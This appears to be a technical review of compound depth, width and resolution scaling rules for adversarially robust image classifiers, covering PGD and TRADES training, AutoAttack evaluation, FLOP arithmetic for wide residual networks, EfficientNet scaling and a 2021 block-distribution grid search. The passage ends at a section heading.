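# Compound scaling rules for adversarially robust residual networks

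## Adversarial training, residual networks and the cost of a network

A compound scaling rule states how a neural network's depth and width should grow together as the amount of computation allowed per image increases. Depth is the number of layers an image passes through, and width is the number of channels (parallel feature maps) in each layer. Researchers have proposed several such rules for image classifiers that must stay correct even when someone has deliberately altered the image to cause a mistake.

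Earlier studies disagree about how depth and width affect robustness. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2022) describes one group that reported deeper networks do better, another that saw no clear relationship between depth or width and robustness, and a third that found width helped in very large networks while depth helped only under certain initialisations. The paper's own rule, RobustScaling, gives seven parts to depth and three to width. How convincing any of these answers looks depends on how one measures robustness and, less obviously, on what one counts as the cost of a network.

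### The attacker and the training objective

An adversarial example is an image that someone has changed slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong. A threat model specifies which changes the attacker may make. Most work on robust residual networks uses the L-infinity threat model, in which the attacker may change every colour value of every pixel by at most ε. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of 32×32 colour images with 10 and 100 classes, ε is usually 8/255, or eight of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. On ImageNet, whose photographs are much larger, it is usually 4/255. In the standard white-box setting, the attacker also knows the network's weights and can compute gradients through it.

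Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that it still classifies correctly under a named attack with a stated limit.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the training problem as a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

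Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $x$ for an image with label $y$, $L$ for the loss, and $\mathcal{S}$ for the set of perturbations that the threat model allows. The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the allowed perturbation that gives the highest loss, and the trainer solves the outer minimization by choosing weights that keep the loss low even under that perturbation. Training on this objective is called adversarial training.

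Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so trainers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). Each step computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, moves every pixel value by a small amount $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, and clips the result back into the allowed range:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)$$

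On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps of size 2/255 from a random starting point. For each of five images from each test set, they also ran PGD from 100,000 random points within the limit, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that a network that withstands PGD will withstand any attack that relies only on gradients. The justification for the outer step is looser. Danskin's theorem implies that the gradient at the worst-case image is a valid direction for improving the weights, but it assumes a smooth loss and an exact maximum, and neither holds here. The adversarial loss still fell steadily during training.

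Interest in network size began with the same work. Separating the whole box of permitted perturbations around each image is harder than separating the images alone, and it requires a more complicated decision boundary. When the group trained small networks against PGD, some predicted the same class for every image, although ordinary training of the same networks worked. Their CIFAR-10 model, a residual network ten times wider than the original, reached 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% robust accuracy under 20 PGD steps (PGD-20). They expected larger networks to do better still, but they had varied capacity as a whole and did not establish which dimension of the network to increase.

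### TRADES

Training only on perturbed images costs clean accuracy, and the trainer has no control over how much. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the objective so that there is a dial. Their method, TRADES, minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[L(f(x), y) + \tfrac{1}{\lambda}\max_{x'} L(f(x), f(x'))\Big]$$

where $f(x)$ is the network's output and $x'$ ranges over the allowed perturbations of $x$. The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second penalises any change in the output between the clean image and its perturbed copy, whatever the label is.

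Raising $1/\lambda$ from 0.1 to 5 on a ResNet-18 (a small residual network) trained on CIFAR-10 increased robust accuracy from 26.5% to 50.6% and reduced clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%. On a larger network, $1/\lambda = 6$ gave 84.92% clean accuracy and 56.61% accuracy under PGD-20, with a perturbation limit of 0.031, slightly below 8/255. Later scaling studies mostly use 6. They have to keep the value fixed because changing it can shift robust accuracy by 24 points, far more than any effect of depth or width they are designed to detect.

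### What ten steps cost

Each PGD step requires a forward and a backward pass through the network, and updating the weights after the last step requires one more of each. *Exploring Model Robustness with Adaptive Networks and Improved Adversarial Training* (2020) therefore puts an iteration with K steps at K+1 times the computation of an ordinary one, so ten-step training requires about eleven times as many passes. *Fast is better than free* (2020) leaves out the final update and gives a factor of N for N steps, while Zhang and colleagues say "more than 10x". For TRADES, the factor is closer to twelve, calculated from its algorithm, because the weight update uses both the clean and the perturbed image.

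*Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019) reports that seven-step adversarial training of one wide residual network on CIFAR-10 took about four days on a Titan X graphics card. Its faster scheme takes the gradient for the pixels from the same backward pass that updates the weights, trains on each batch several times in a row, and cuts the number of epochs to match. *Exploring Model Robustness with Adaptive Networks and Improved Adversarial Training* reports that such schemes produce robustness similar to that of PGD training.

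The two main studies of depth and width nevertheless used full multi-step adversarial training on CIFAR. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, trained 125 depth configurations with ten attack steps of size 2/255. Huang, Lu and colleagues trained more than 1,200 networks, with ten steps on CIFAR and seven on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The computation this requires probably explains why so much of the evidence comes from small images. The shape of the network also affects the compute budget, because ten-step training performs any unnecessary computation in a forward pass eleven times per batch.

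### Measuring robust accuracy

Robust accuracy is always an upper estimate, because a better attack might succeed where the tested one failed. For several years, stronger attacks broke published defences soon after publication. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attributed part of the problem to PGD itself. Its fixed step size works for some networks and fails on others. Also, when a network is extremely confident, the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss shrinks to zero in finite-precision arithmetic, which gives PGD no direction in which to change the input.

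Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- a version of PGD that halves its own step size when progress stalls, for 100 iterations on the cross-entropy loss;
- the same method on a loss that does not change when the network's outputs are rescaled, aimed in turn at nine wrong classes;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision, again with nine target classes;
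- Square Attack, a random search with 5,000 queries and no gradients.

AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail on it. Across 49 deterministic models from recent papers, it gave a lower robust accuracy than originally reported for all but one, and for 13 of them the drop exceeded ten points. One defence fell from 66.9% to 26.93%. The drop was much smaller for plain adversarial training. Mądry's CIFAR-10 model went from 47.04% to 44.04% and the TRADES model from 56.43% to 53.08%. The conjecture about PGD was therefore a few points too optimistic.

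A difference of a few percentage points still matters when comparing architectures. Huang, Lu and colleagues trained WRN-28-10, a standard wide residual network, with TRADES and measured 55.90% accuracy under PGD-20 and 51.66% under AutoAttack. This four-point gap between attacks on the same network is larger than many of the gaps between networks of different shapes, so comparisons of depth and width are meaningful only when both networks face the same attack. The AutoAttack figure had a standard deviation of 0.29 points across three training runs, which gives a rough idea of how small a difference is meaningful.

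### The three-stage wide residual network

A residual block outputs $x + F(x)$, where $x$ is its input and $F$ is a short stack of convolutions that computes a correction. The skip connection, which carries $x$ forward unchanged, makes very deep networks trainable. By 2016 designers had built networks of a thousand thin layers this way. In *Wide Residual Networks*, Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016) argued that such networks were too deep and too thin. With ordinary training on CIFAR-10, their 40-layer network with four times the usual number of channels had an error rate of 4.53%, against 4.92% for a thin 1,001-layer network at the same batch size. It also had fewer parameters (8.9 million against 10.2 million) and trained eight times as fast. Robustness researchers adopted these wide networks largely unchanged, including their proportions, which Zagoruyko and Komodakis had chosen for clean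 accuracy.

In the CIFAR layout, a first convolution, the stem, turns the 32×32 image into 16 channels. Three stages of residual blocks follow, with spatial resolutions of 32×32, 16×16 and 8×8. Their base channel counts of 16, 32 and 64 are multiplied by a widening factor. After the third stage, the network averages each channel over the image and passes the result to a linear classifier. The basic block has two 3×3 convolutions, with batch normalisation (a rescaling of activations) and a ReLU (which sets negative values to zero) before each one.

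A bottleneck block instead uses a 1×1 convolution to cut the number of channels, a 3×3 convolution on the reduced set, and a 1×1 convolution to restore the original number. RobustScaling sets the depths and widths of the RobustResNet family. These networks build on the bottleneck block, so the formulas below do not apply to them unchanged.

Huang, Wang and colleagues and Huang, Lu and colleagues both write $D_i$ for the number of blocks in stage $i$ and $W_i$ for its widening factor. The older name WRN-d-k describes the special case in which all three stages have the same depth and widening factor, where d is the total number of convolutional layers and k is the widening factor. Each block has two convolutional layers, so adding one block to every stage adds six layers. The four remaining layers are the stem and three 1×1 convolutions on skip connections where the channel count changes. WRN-28-10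 thus has $D = (4, 4, 4)$ and $W = (10, 10, 10)$, and WRN-34-10 has five blocks per stage.

### What depth and width cost

Zagoruyko and Komodakis note that parameters and computation grow linearly with the number of blocks and quadratically with the widening factor. This growth can be worked out more exactly for each stage from the network's layout, using the arithmetic below.

A 3×3 convolution from $c$ channels to $c$ channels has $9c^2$ weights, so a basic block, which contains two such convolutions, has $18c^2$. The network applies each weight once at every position of the feature map, so the number of multiply-adds in a forward pass (which this literature counts as FLOPs) is the number of weights times the number of positions.

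| Stage | Channels | Weights per block | Positions | Multiply-adds per block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $16W_1$ | $4{,}608\,W_1^2$ | 1,024 | $4.72\text{M} \times W_1^2$ |
| 2 | $32W_2$ | $18{,}432\,W_2^2$ | 256 | $4.72\text{M} \times W_2^2$ |
| 3 | $64W_3$ | $73{,}728\,W_3^2$ | 64 | $4.72\text{M} \times W_3^2$ |

The last column comes out the same in every row because two changes cancel. From one stage to the next the base channel count doubles, which quadruples the weights, while the resolution halves in each direction, which leaves a quarter of the positions. Summing over blocks gives

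$$\text{FLOPs} \approx 4.72 \times 10^6 \,(D_1W_1^2 + D_2W_2^2 + D_3W_3^2)$$

$$\text{Parameters} \approx 4{,}608\,D_1W_1^2 + 18{,}432\,D_2W_2^2 + 73{,}728\,D_3W_3^2$$

For WRN-28-10 the sum in the first formula is 3 × 4 × 100 = 1,200, hence 5.66 billion FLOPs. The second formula gives 38.7 million parameters. Huang, Lu and colleagues publish 5.20 billion and 36.5 million. Their figures for three larger networks allow further checks:

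| Network | Blocks per stage | FLOPs, formula | FLOPs, published | Parameters, formula | Parameters, published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 4 | 5.66G | 5.20G | 38.7M | 36.5M |
| WRN-34-12 | 5 | 10.2G | 9.60G | 69.7M | 66.5M |
| WRN-46-14 | 7 | 19.4G | 18.6G | 132.8M | 128M |
| WRN-70-16 | 11 | 39.9G | 38.8G | 272.5M | 267M |

The estimates are too high because the formulas assume that every convolution in a stage has as many input channels as output channels. The first convolution of each stage has fewer input channels. In WRN-28-10, it receives 16 channels instead of 160 in stage 1, 160 instead of 320 in stage 2, and 320 instead of 640 in stage 3. Correcting for this and adding the small layers that the formulas omit gives 36.5 million parameters and 5.24 billion FLOPs. The error occurs once per stage regardless of the number of blocks, so its share of the published FLOPs falls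 with depth, from 9% at four blocks per stage to under 3% at eleven.

The square on $W$ is what makes the choice between depth and width a real one. Doubling the width of a stage costs as much as quadrupling its depth. For the price of WRN-28-10, with four blocks per stage at widening factor 10, one could have sixteen blocks per stage at factor 5, or a single block per stage at factor 20. By the formulas all three have the same FLOPs and the same number of parameters. (They would not run equally fast, since a graphics card handles a few wide layers more efficiently than many narrow ones.)

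### Equal FLOPs and equal parameters

In networks with the same depth and width in all three stages, FLOPs are proportional to parameters, at about 146 multiply-adds per parameter by the formulas. Holding either one constant across such networks therefore holds the other constant too.

FLOPs and parameters are no longer proportional once the stages differ in depth or width. One unit of $DW^2$ adds 4.72 million FLOPs in any stage, but it adds 4,608 parameters in stage 1 and 73,728 in stage 3, sixteen times as many. In a uniform network, stage 3 accounts for a third of the computation and about 76% of the weights. Moving two blocks of WRN-28-10 from stage 3 to stage 1, so that $D = (6, 4, 2)$, leaves the FLOP estimate unchanged but lowers the parameter estimate from 38.7 million to 24.9 million. Moving two blocks from stage 1 to stage 3 instead raises it to 52.5 million.

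Published networks show the same effect. Huang, Wang and colleagues highlight a configuration with depths 9, 7 and 1 and widening factor 10, which they note has half the parameters of WRN-34-10. By the first formula, it also needs about 13% more computation. The mismatch is larger for WRN-34-R, a network from the same group, which advised cutting back the last stage. Huang, Lu and colleagues list it at 68.1 million parameters and 19.1 billion FLOPs, and WRN-34-12 at 66.5 million and 9.60 billion. Matching networks by parameter count would treat these two as the same size, though WRN-34-R needs about twice as much computation per image.

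Scaling rules for robust networks tend to move capacity out of stage 3, which saves parameters at equal FLOPs more or less automatically, whether or not it improves robustness. A network with more of its capacity in the early stages uses more computation than others with the same number of parameters, and some of its advantage may come from that. Comparing networks at equal FLOPs removes the extra computation but leaves this network with fewer weights.

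## EfficientNet's compound rule, for clean accuracy and under adversarial training

CIFAR images are all 32×32 pixels, so a designer with a fixed budget can choose only between depth and width. On ImageNet, the designer can also raise the input resolution. In *EfficientNet*, Tan and Le (2019) proposed a rule for increasing depth, width and resolution together, which they named compound scaling. They fitted the rule to clean accuracy. A year later, another group used the resulting networks for adversarial training without changing the proportions.

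### The rule

Tan and Le start from a small baseline network and leave the type of layer in each stage alone. They multiply the number of layers in every stage by $d$, the number of channels by $w$, and the height and width of the input image by $r$. Using the same three multipliers throughout the network reduces a very large design problem to three numbers, and the rule then reduces these to one:

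$$d = \alpha^{\phi}, \quad w = \beta^{\phi}, \quad r = \gamma^{\phi}, \qquad \text{with } \alpha\,\beta^2\,\gamma^2 \approx 2 \text{ and } \alpha, \beta, \gamma \ge 1$$

The user picks $\phi$ according to the compute available. The constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ fix how much of it goes to each dimension.

Width is squared for the same reason as in the wide residual networks: widening raises both the input and the output channels of each convolution. Resolution is squared because doubling it makes every feature map twice as high and twice as wide, so the network applies its weights at four times as many positions. Total FLOPs therefore grow as $d\,w^2r^2$, and the constraint makes each unit of $\phi$ roughly double them. (EfficientNets also contain depthwise convolutions, which filter each channel separately and whose cost grows only linearly with width, so for them the doubling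 is approximate.)

Tan and Le scale depth, width and resolution together because a larger image spreads the same object over more pixels. The network then needs more layers for one unit's receptive field to cover the whole object, and more channels to capture the finer detail. When they widened the baseline alone, accuracy soon levelled off. Widening a version with twice the depth and a higher resolution gave much better accuracy for the same FLOPs.

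### Where 1.2, 1.1 and 1.15 come from

An automated search over layer types, which rewarded accuracy and penalised FLOPs, produced the baseline, EfficientNet-B0. It has 5.3 million parameters and needs 0.39 billion FLOPs per image. To find the constants, Tan and Le set $\phi = 1$, which allows about twice B0's FLOPs, and ran a small grid search over the combinations that satisfy the constraint. The best values were $\alpha = 1.2$, $\beta = 1.1$ and $\gamma = 1.15$. They kept these fixed and raised $\phi$ to produce the larger networks, B1 to B7. They acknowledge that searching around a large network might find better constants, but this would take a prohibitive amount of compute.

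The product $1.2 \times 1.1^2 \times 1.15^2$ is 1.92, slightly under the target of 2. Because the three factors multiply, logarithms show how one step divides the extra compute:

| Dimension | Growth per step | Growth in FLOPs | Share of the extra compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 1.20 | 1.20 | 28% |
| Width | 1.10 | 1.21 | 29% |
| Resolution | 1.15 | 1.32 | 43% |

In EfficientNet's rule, resolution takes the largest share of compute, although its multiplier is smaller than that of depth. If the image size is fixed, as on CIFAR, the remaining constants imply an almost even split of compute, with 49% for depth and 51% for width. RobustScaling's 7:3 ratio is between block counts and widening factors, so it is not directly comparable with this compute split.

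Tan and Le's released networks follow the formula only loosely. B1 uses 1.8 times the FLOPs of B0, close to a full step, but its images measure 240 pixels a side instead of 224, an increase of 7% rather than the formula's 15%. B7 follows it more closely, with 95 times B0's FLOPs and 600-pixel images, where seven full steps would give 96 times and 596 pixels.

### Compound against one-dimensional scaling

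To test the rule, Tan and Le scaled several networks to similar FLOPs in different ways and trained each on ImageNet. The table gives clean accuracy, with billions of FLOPs in brackets.

| Base network | Depth only | Width only | Resolution only | Compound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 79.0% (1.8) | 78.9% (1.8) | 79.1% (1.9) | 81.1% (1.8) |
| ResNet-50 | 78.1% (16.2) | 77.7% (14.7) | 77.5% (16.4) | 78.8% (16.7) |
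| MobileNetV2 | 76.8% (1.2) | 76.4% (1.1) | 74.8% (1.2) | 77.4% (1.3) |
| MobileNetV1 | not tested | 74.2% (2.2) | 72.7% (2.2) | 75.6% (2.3) |

Compound scaling gave the best accuracy for every network. It beat the best single dimension by 2.0 points for B0, the network on which Tan and Le had searched for the constants, and by 1.4 points for MobileNetV1. For ResNet-50, the standard residual network in the table, it beat depth scaling by only 0.7 points and used 3% more FLOPs. For MobileNetV2, the gain over the best single dimension was 0.6 points, again with slightly more compute.

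EfficientNet-B7 reached 84.3% with 66 million parameters, matching a network with 557 million. Tan and Le credit this to a combination of better baseline, scaling and training settings. Comparing EfficientNet with other families therefore does not isolate the effect of the scaling rule, so the table above is more useful evidence.

### Activations and running time

Networks with equal FLOPs can run at different speeds, because graphics cards often spend more time moving the layers' outputs through memory than doing the arithmetic. In *Fast and Accurate Model Scaling*, Dollár, Singh and Girshick (2021) looked at activations, the numbers that the convolutional layers output for one image. If we ignore filter size, a layer with $w$ channels on an $r \times r$ map performs $w^2r^2$ multiply-adds but outputs only $wr^2$ numbers. Quadrupling a network's FLOPs by widening it therefore doubles its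 activations, while doing so by adding layers or enlarging the images quadruples them.

When EfficientNet-B0 was scaled in four ways, to as much as 100 times its original FLOPs, the time for one epoch of ImageNet training on eight GPUs had a correlation of 0.99 with activations, 0.81 with FLOPs and 0.56 with parameters. Across scaled versions of three base networks, the correlation with activations fell to 0.95, because the networks use different operations, and in some very large networks arithmetic became the bottleneck again.

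Dollár and colleagues then varied the share of the extra compute that goes to width and divided the rest equally between depth and resolution. A sixteenfold increase in FLOPs multiplies activations by about ten when each dimension gets a third, and by about five when width gets 80%. Accuracy was much the same for every share they tried below 100%, and clearly worse only when all the extra compute went to width.

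In one of their comparisons, B0 scaled to 4.1 billion FLOPs with 80% going to width reached 82.3% accuracy and took 11.1 minutes per epoch. The original EfficientNet-B4, at 4.4 billion FLOPs, reached 82.6% and took 19.2 minutes. When both trained for twice as long, the accuracy gap shrank to 0.1 points.

An equal three-way split matched the original constants in both accuracy and running time without a grid search, so the search may be unnecessary. Clean accuracy seems to depend on increasing all three dimensions, while their exact proportions mostly affect how fast the network runs.

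The same count also works for the wide residual networks of the CIFAR studies. With the layout in the previous section, a basic block outputs $32{,}768\,W_1$ activations in stage 1, $16{,}384\,W_2$ in stage 2 and $8{,}192\,W_3$ in stage 3. A network with sixteen blocks per stage and widening factor 5 uses the same FLOPs as WRN-28-10 but produces twice as many activations. Moving two blocks of WRN-28-10 from stage 3 to stage 1 leaves FLOPs unchanged and adds about 21% to the activations. If the relation that Dollár and colleagues measured holds for these networks, deep and narrow designs and designs with most of their capacity in the early stages will train more slowly than expected from their FLOPs.

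### Training length and overfitting

In *Revisiting ResNets*, Bello, Fedus and colleagues (2021) questioned whether a single split can be right for every training run. They trained residual networks on ImageNet over a grid of widths, depths (26 to 400 layers) and image sizes (128 to 448 pixels), and compared width with depth scaling in runs of 10, 100 and 350 epochs.

In the 10-epoch runs, widening the network gave the best accuracy for a given running time. At 100 epochs, whether widening or deepening was better depended on the image size. At 350 epochs, deepening was much better at every image size, and widening sometimes reduced accuracy even with stronger regularisation (measures that discourage a network from memorising its training set).

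Bello and colleagues suspect overfitting. Widening a network adds parameters in every stage, including the last, where each block has the most. Their deeper networks add most of their new blocks in the two middle stages, where a block has far fewer weights than one in the last stage for the same FLOPs, as in the CIFAR networks. They advise adding depth when a network can overfit and width otherwise.

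They name two mistakes: deriving a rule from small networks or short runs and extrapolating it to large ones, and deriving it from a single baseline. EfficientNet's rule is their example of both. Tan and Le fixed the image size before searching for B0, so if that size was wrong for the budget, the constants fitted around B0 would be wrong too.

The rule fared worst on resolution. In the grid of residual networks, going beyond 320 pixels brought diminishing returns, whereas B7 uses 600. When Bello and colleagues retrained EfficientNets on smaller images without changing depth or width, the networks offered a better trade-off between speed and accuracy. One of their residual networks, using 256-pixel images, matched EfficientNet-B6's 84.0% accuracy and ran a training step 2.7 times as fast on Google's TPUs, despite using 1.8 times the FLOPs. Part of that result comes from the training recipe.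 In a separate breakdown for a 200-layer network, better training methods accounted for 3.2 points of the 4.4-point accuracy gain.

Tan and Le (2021) revised their own rule in the same direction in *EfficientNetV2* and capped the image size for inference at 480 pixels. Training B6 on 380-pixel images instead of 512-pixel ones had raised its accuracy from 84.3% to 84.6% and increased its speed by 80% at the same batch size.

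They also gave up scaling every stage equally, but the clean-accuracy studies disagree about what to do instead. The revised EfficientNets add extra layers in their later stages, while Bello and colleagues put most new blocks in the middle. Dollár and colleagues compared scaled networks with ones chosen by random search at the same FLOPs and found that the searched networks had fewer blocks in the last stage. One searched network beat its scaled counterpart by 0.6 points with 22.4 million parameters against 36.2 million.

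### A smoother activation for adversarial training

None of this work tested adversarially trained networks. *Smooth Adversarial Training* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2020) was the first paper to use EfficientNet's rule under adversarial training, and both of the rule's inventors worked on it. The experiments used ImageNet with a perturbation limit of 4/255. To limit computation, the team used a single attack step during training, which then took only about 1.5 times as long as ordinary training. They measured robust accuracy with a 200-step attack (PGD-200).

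Xie and colleagues mainly studied the activation function. The slope of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 where its input crosses zero. Adversarial training uses gradients twice, once to perturb the image and once to update the weights, so they suspected that this jump harms it more than it harms ordinary training.

They first tested the idea on a ResNet-50 that kept ReLU in the forward pass but used the slope of a close, smooth approximation to ReLU in the backward pass. With ReLU in both passes, the network reached 33.0% robust accuracy. Smoothing only the gradients used to perturb the image raised this to 34.5%, and smoothing only those used to update the weights raised it to 35.8%. Doing both gave 36.9%, with clean accuracy almost unchanged.

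Replacing ReLU in both passes worked even better. The best replacement was SiLU, which multiplies its input $x$ by the sigmoid of $x$, a smooth curve rising from 0 to 1. It raised robust accuracy from 33.0% to 42.3% and clean accuracy from 68.8% to 69.7%. Unlike ReLU, SiLU also gives non-zero outputs for negative inputs, so Xie and colleagues built a smooth function that outputs zero for them. This function reached 40.3% robust accuracy, which suggests that smoothness accounts for most of the improvement.

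The result holds only partly on CIFAR-10. Some smooth functions improved a small residual network's robustness under AutoAttack by 0.7 to 2.3 points, but SiLU significantly reduced it and raised training error by 4.1 points. Xie and colleagues attributed this to the sensitivity of CIFAR-10 training to its settings and left the question unresolved. Later work on robust residual blocks returned to the choice of activation.

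Their ImageNet figures also come from PGD alone. Increasing the attack from 50 to 200 steps lowered the SiLU network's robust accuracy only from 42.7% to 42.3%, so PGD had nearly converged. AutoAttack might still lower the accuracy by a few more points, as it did for adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10.

### Scaling residual networks under attack

Using the SiLU activation, Xie and colleagues increased ResNet-50's depth, width and input resolution, first separately and then together. For width they used ResNeXt networks, which widen the 3×3 convolution in each bottleneck block but split it into 32 groups of channels to reduce computation.

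They give no FLOPs for this comparison, so the gains are hard to judge. The compute column below is an estimate. For depth, it uses the number of blocks and, for ResNet-152, published FLOPs. For resolution, it uses the number of pixels. For width, it uses the number of weights in one first-stage block: 69,632 in ResNet-50, 70,144 in the narrower ResNeXt and 149,504 in the wider one. Dollár and colleagues list ResNet-50 at 4.1 billion FLOPs and a ResNeXt-50 at 4.2 billion, in line with the first two counts.

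| Change to ResNet-50 | Estimated compute | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD-200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 69.7% | 42.3% |
| Twice as deep (ResNet-101) | 2 | 72.9% | 45.5% |
| Three times as deep (ResNet-152) | 2.7 | 73.9% | 46.0% |
| Twice as wide, grouped | 1.0 | 71.2% | 42.5% |
| Four times as wide, grouped | 2.1 | 73.6% | 45.1% |
| 299-pixel images | 1.8 | 70.9% | 43.8% |
| 380-pixel images | 2.9 | 71.6% | 44.1% |
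| Three times as deep, four times as wide, 380-pixel images | 16 to 17 | 78.2% | 51.2% |

Every change helped, which was surprising for resolution. A larger image gives the attacker more pixels to alter, so researchers had generally expected it to reduce robustness. Xie and colleagues conjecture that larger images improve training by allowing stronger attacks, and that they also let the network learn better features.

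They conclude that compound scaling is much more effective than scaling a single dimension. The network scaled in all three dimensions gained the most, 8.9 points of robust accuracy, but by the estimate above it also used about six times the compute of ResNet-152. Per doubling of compute, scaling depth added about 2.6 points, width 2.5, resolution 1.2 and all three together 2.2. The compound figure covers four doublings, and returns usually shrink as networks grow, so this comparison is not enough to conclude that compound scaling is worse. But the experiment also cannot establish the advantage Tan and Le found at equal FLOPs.

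The table offers some indirect support for scaling several dimensions together. The gains from depth, width and 380-pixel images, measured separately, add up to 8.3 points, close to the 8.9 from combining them. The gains from depth alone were already leveling off, with only half a point added between ResNet-101 and ResNet-152. If gains from different dimensions add up while each one levels off, dividing a large compute budget among several dimensions should work better than using it all on one. Xie and colleagues did not run the equal-FLOPs comparison that would settle this.

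With ReLU, the pattern was similar but accuracy was lower. ResNet-152 reached 39.4%, the wider ResNeXt 36.7%, the network with 380-pixel images 36.9%, and the one scaled in all three dimensions 46.3%. The three networks scaled in a single dimension all scored below the unscaled ResNet-50 with SiLU, so changing the activation raised accuracy more than doubling or nearly tripling the compute along one dimension. A comparison of scaling rules therefore has to hold the activation fixed, or the effect of the activation can easily be mistaken for the effect of scaling.

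When Xie and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with ReLU for 200 epochs instead of 100, its training loss fell and its clean accuracy rose by 2.6 points, but its robust accuracy dropped by 1.8 points. They describe this as a trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, but it also looks like overfitting to the perturbed training images. If so, Bello and colleagues' advice would favour depth over width for robust networks, although they only tested it on clean accuracy.

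### EfficientNet-B0 to L1

Xie and colleagues then replaced the residual networks with EfficientNets and kept the same training settings. Tan and Le had already built EfficientNet with SiLU, so Xie and colleagues did not need to change the activation. B0 reached 65.1% clean and 37.6% robust accuracy, and B7 reached 79.8% and 57.0%.

With adversarial training, robust accuracy rose by 19.4 points from the smallest EfficientNet to the largest. Clean accuracy rose by 7.2 points over the same networks in Tan and Le's ordinary training. The two studies used different training recipes, and B0's robust accuracy was much lower than its clean accuracy, but the difference in gains fits the older observation that adversarial training needs larger networks.

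B7's robust accuracy was also 5.8 points higher than that of the residual network that Xie and colleagues had scaled in all three dimensions. If B7 used its standard 600-pixel images, it needed only a little over half as many FLOPs. It is unclear how much of this lead comes from the network's proportions, because B7 also uses different blocks and larger images.

The largest network in the study, EfficientNet-L1, does not follow the compound rule. It belongs to a series that other researchers built by enlarging B7. According to *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* (2019), the larger L2 is wider and deeper than B7 but takes smaller images, so the series departs from the rule's emphasis on resolution. Trained with the same recipe as B7, L1 reached 80.5% clean accuracy and 58.0% robust accuracy, which is one point more robust accuracy than B7.

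Xie and colleagues then trained L1 with a stronger recipe that doubled the epochs to 200, added regularisation and data augmentation, averaged the weights over training, and stopped early to protect robustness. L1 reached 82.2% clean accuracy and 58.6% under PGD-200. The best earlier result they cite was 72.7% and 47.0%, from a ResNet-152 with a different smooth activation. They attribute the improvement mainly to the better activation and the stronger architecture.

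Adversarial training also reduced L1's clean accuracy only slightly. Ordinary training with the stronger recipe gave 84.1%, 1.9 points higher than adversarial training. The corresponding gap for ResNet-50 was 7.1 points.

### The search nobody ran

Tan and Le chose the proportions of all these EfficientNets, up to B7, based on clean accuracy. Xie and colleagues did not repeat the grid search with adversarial training to find the constants that gave the highest robust accuracy, or compare different ways of scaling one EfficientNet to the same FLOPs. They chose the proportions of their scaled residual network by hand and say that these could be suboptimal. Their results show that a network scaled for clean accuracy gains a good deal of robustness as it grows, but not whether a different division of B7's 37 billion FLOPs would have exceeded 57.0%.

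Such a search would probably have been feasible, since B0 is the smallest network in the family and single-step adversarial training takes only about 1.5 times the compute of ordinary training. It might also have produced a different rule. By the estimates above, resolution brought the residual networks the smallest gain in robust accuracy per unit of compute, with both SiLU and ReLU. EfficientNet's rule gives resolution 43% of every scaling step, more than either depth or width.

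## The 2021 grid search that found no joint rule for depth and width

In 2021, Huang, Wang and colleagues searched for the best depth and width proportions for residual networks under adversarial training on CIFAR-10. They found depth settings and width settings that improved robustness separately, but combining the two brought no further gain.

### 125 ways to distribute the blocks

The search started from WRN-34-10, which has five blocks per stage. It kept the widening factor at 10 and gave each of the three stages 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 blocks, for 125 combinations. Every network was trained with the same PGD adversarial training, with a perturbation limit of 8/255, and tested against PGD-20 on the whole test set.

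Parameter count was a poor guide to robustness. Some networks with 20 million parameters were more robust than networks with over 80 million. Among networks with around 20 million parameters, robust accuracy varied by about 6 points depending on where the blocks were. WRN-34-10 ranked 45th. The table shows the five best networks and WRN-34-10, with FLOPs estimated from the cost formula.

| Blocks per stage | Parameters | FLOPs, formula | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD-20) |
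|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9-7-1 | 22.19M | 8.0G | 86.84% | 54.03% |
| 9-9-1 | 25.88M | 9.0G | 86.90% | 53.65% |
| 7-9-3 | 39.71M | 9.0G | 86.91% | 53.16% |
| 7-7-1 | 21.27M | 7.1G | 87.01% | 52.97% |
| 7-5-1 | 17.58M | 6.1G | 86.82% | 52.93% |
| 5-5-5 (WRN-34-10) | 46.16M | 7.1G | 87.06% | 51.43% |

All five have a short last stage. Three of them, including the best one, also use more computation than WRN-34-10, which could account for part of their lead. But the 7-7-1 network has the same FLOPs as WRN-34-10 and less than half the parameters, and its robust accuracy is 1.5 points higher. The 7-5-1 network does equally well with 13% less computation. Shortening the last stage therefore seems to help even without extra computation.

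The order within the top five is less certain. WRN-34-10 scored 51.43% in this experiment and 52.04% in the later width experiment, so two results for the same design can differ by 0.6 points. Chance probably also raised the score of the best of the 125 networks somewhat.

Huang, Wang and colleagues changed one stage of WRN-34-10 at a time. Removing blocks from stage 1 or 2 lowered robust accuracy, while removing them from stage 3 raised it. They concluded that extra parameters help only in the first two stages. *GRAPE* (2026), a paper on enlarging networks gradually during adversarial training, still cites this result.

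### Narrowing the last stage

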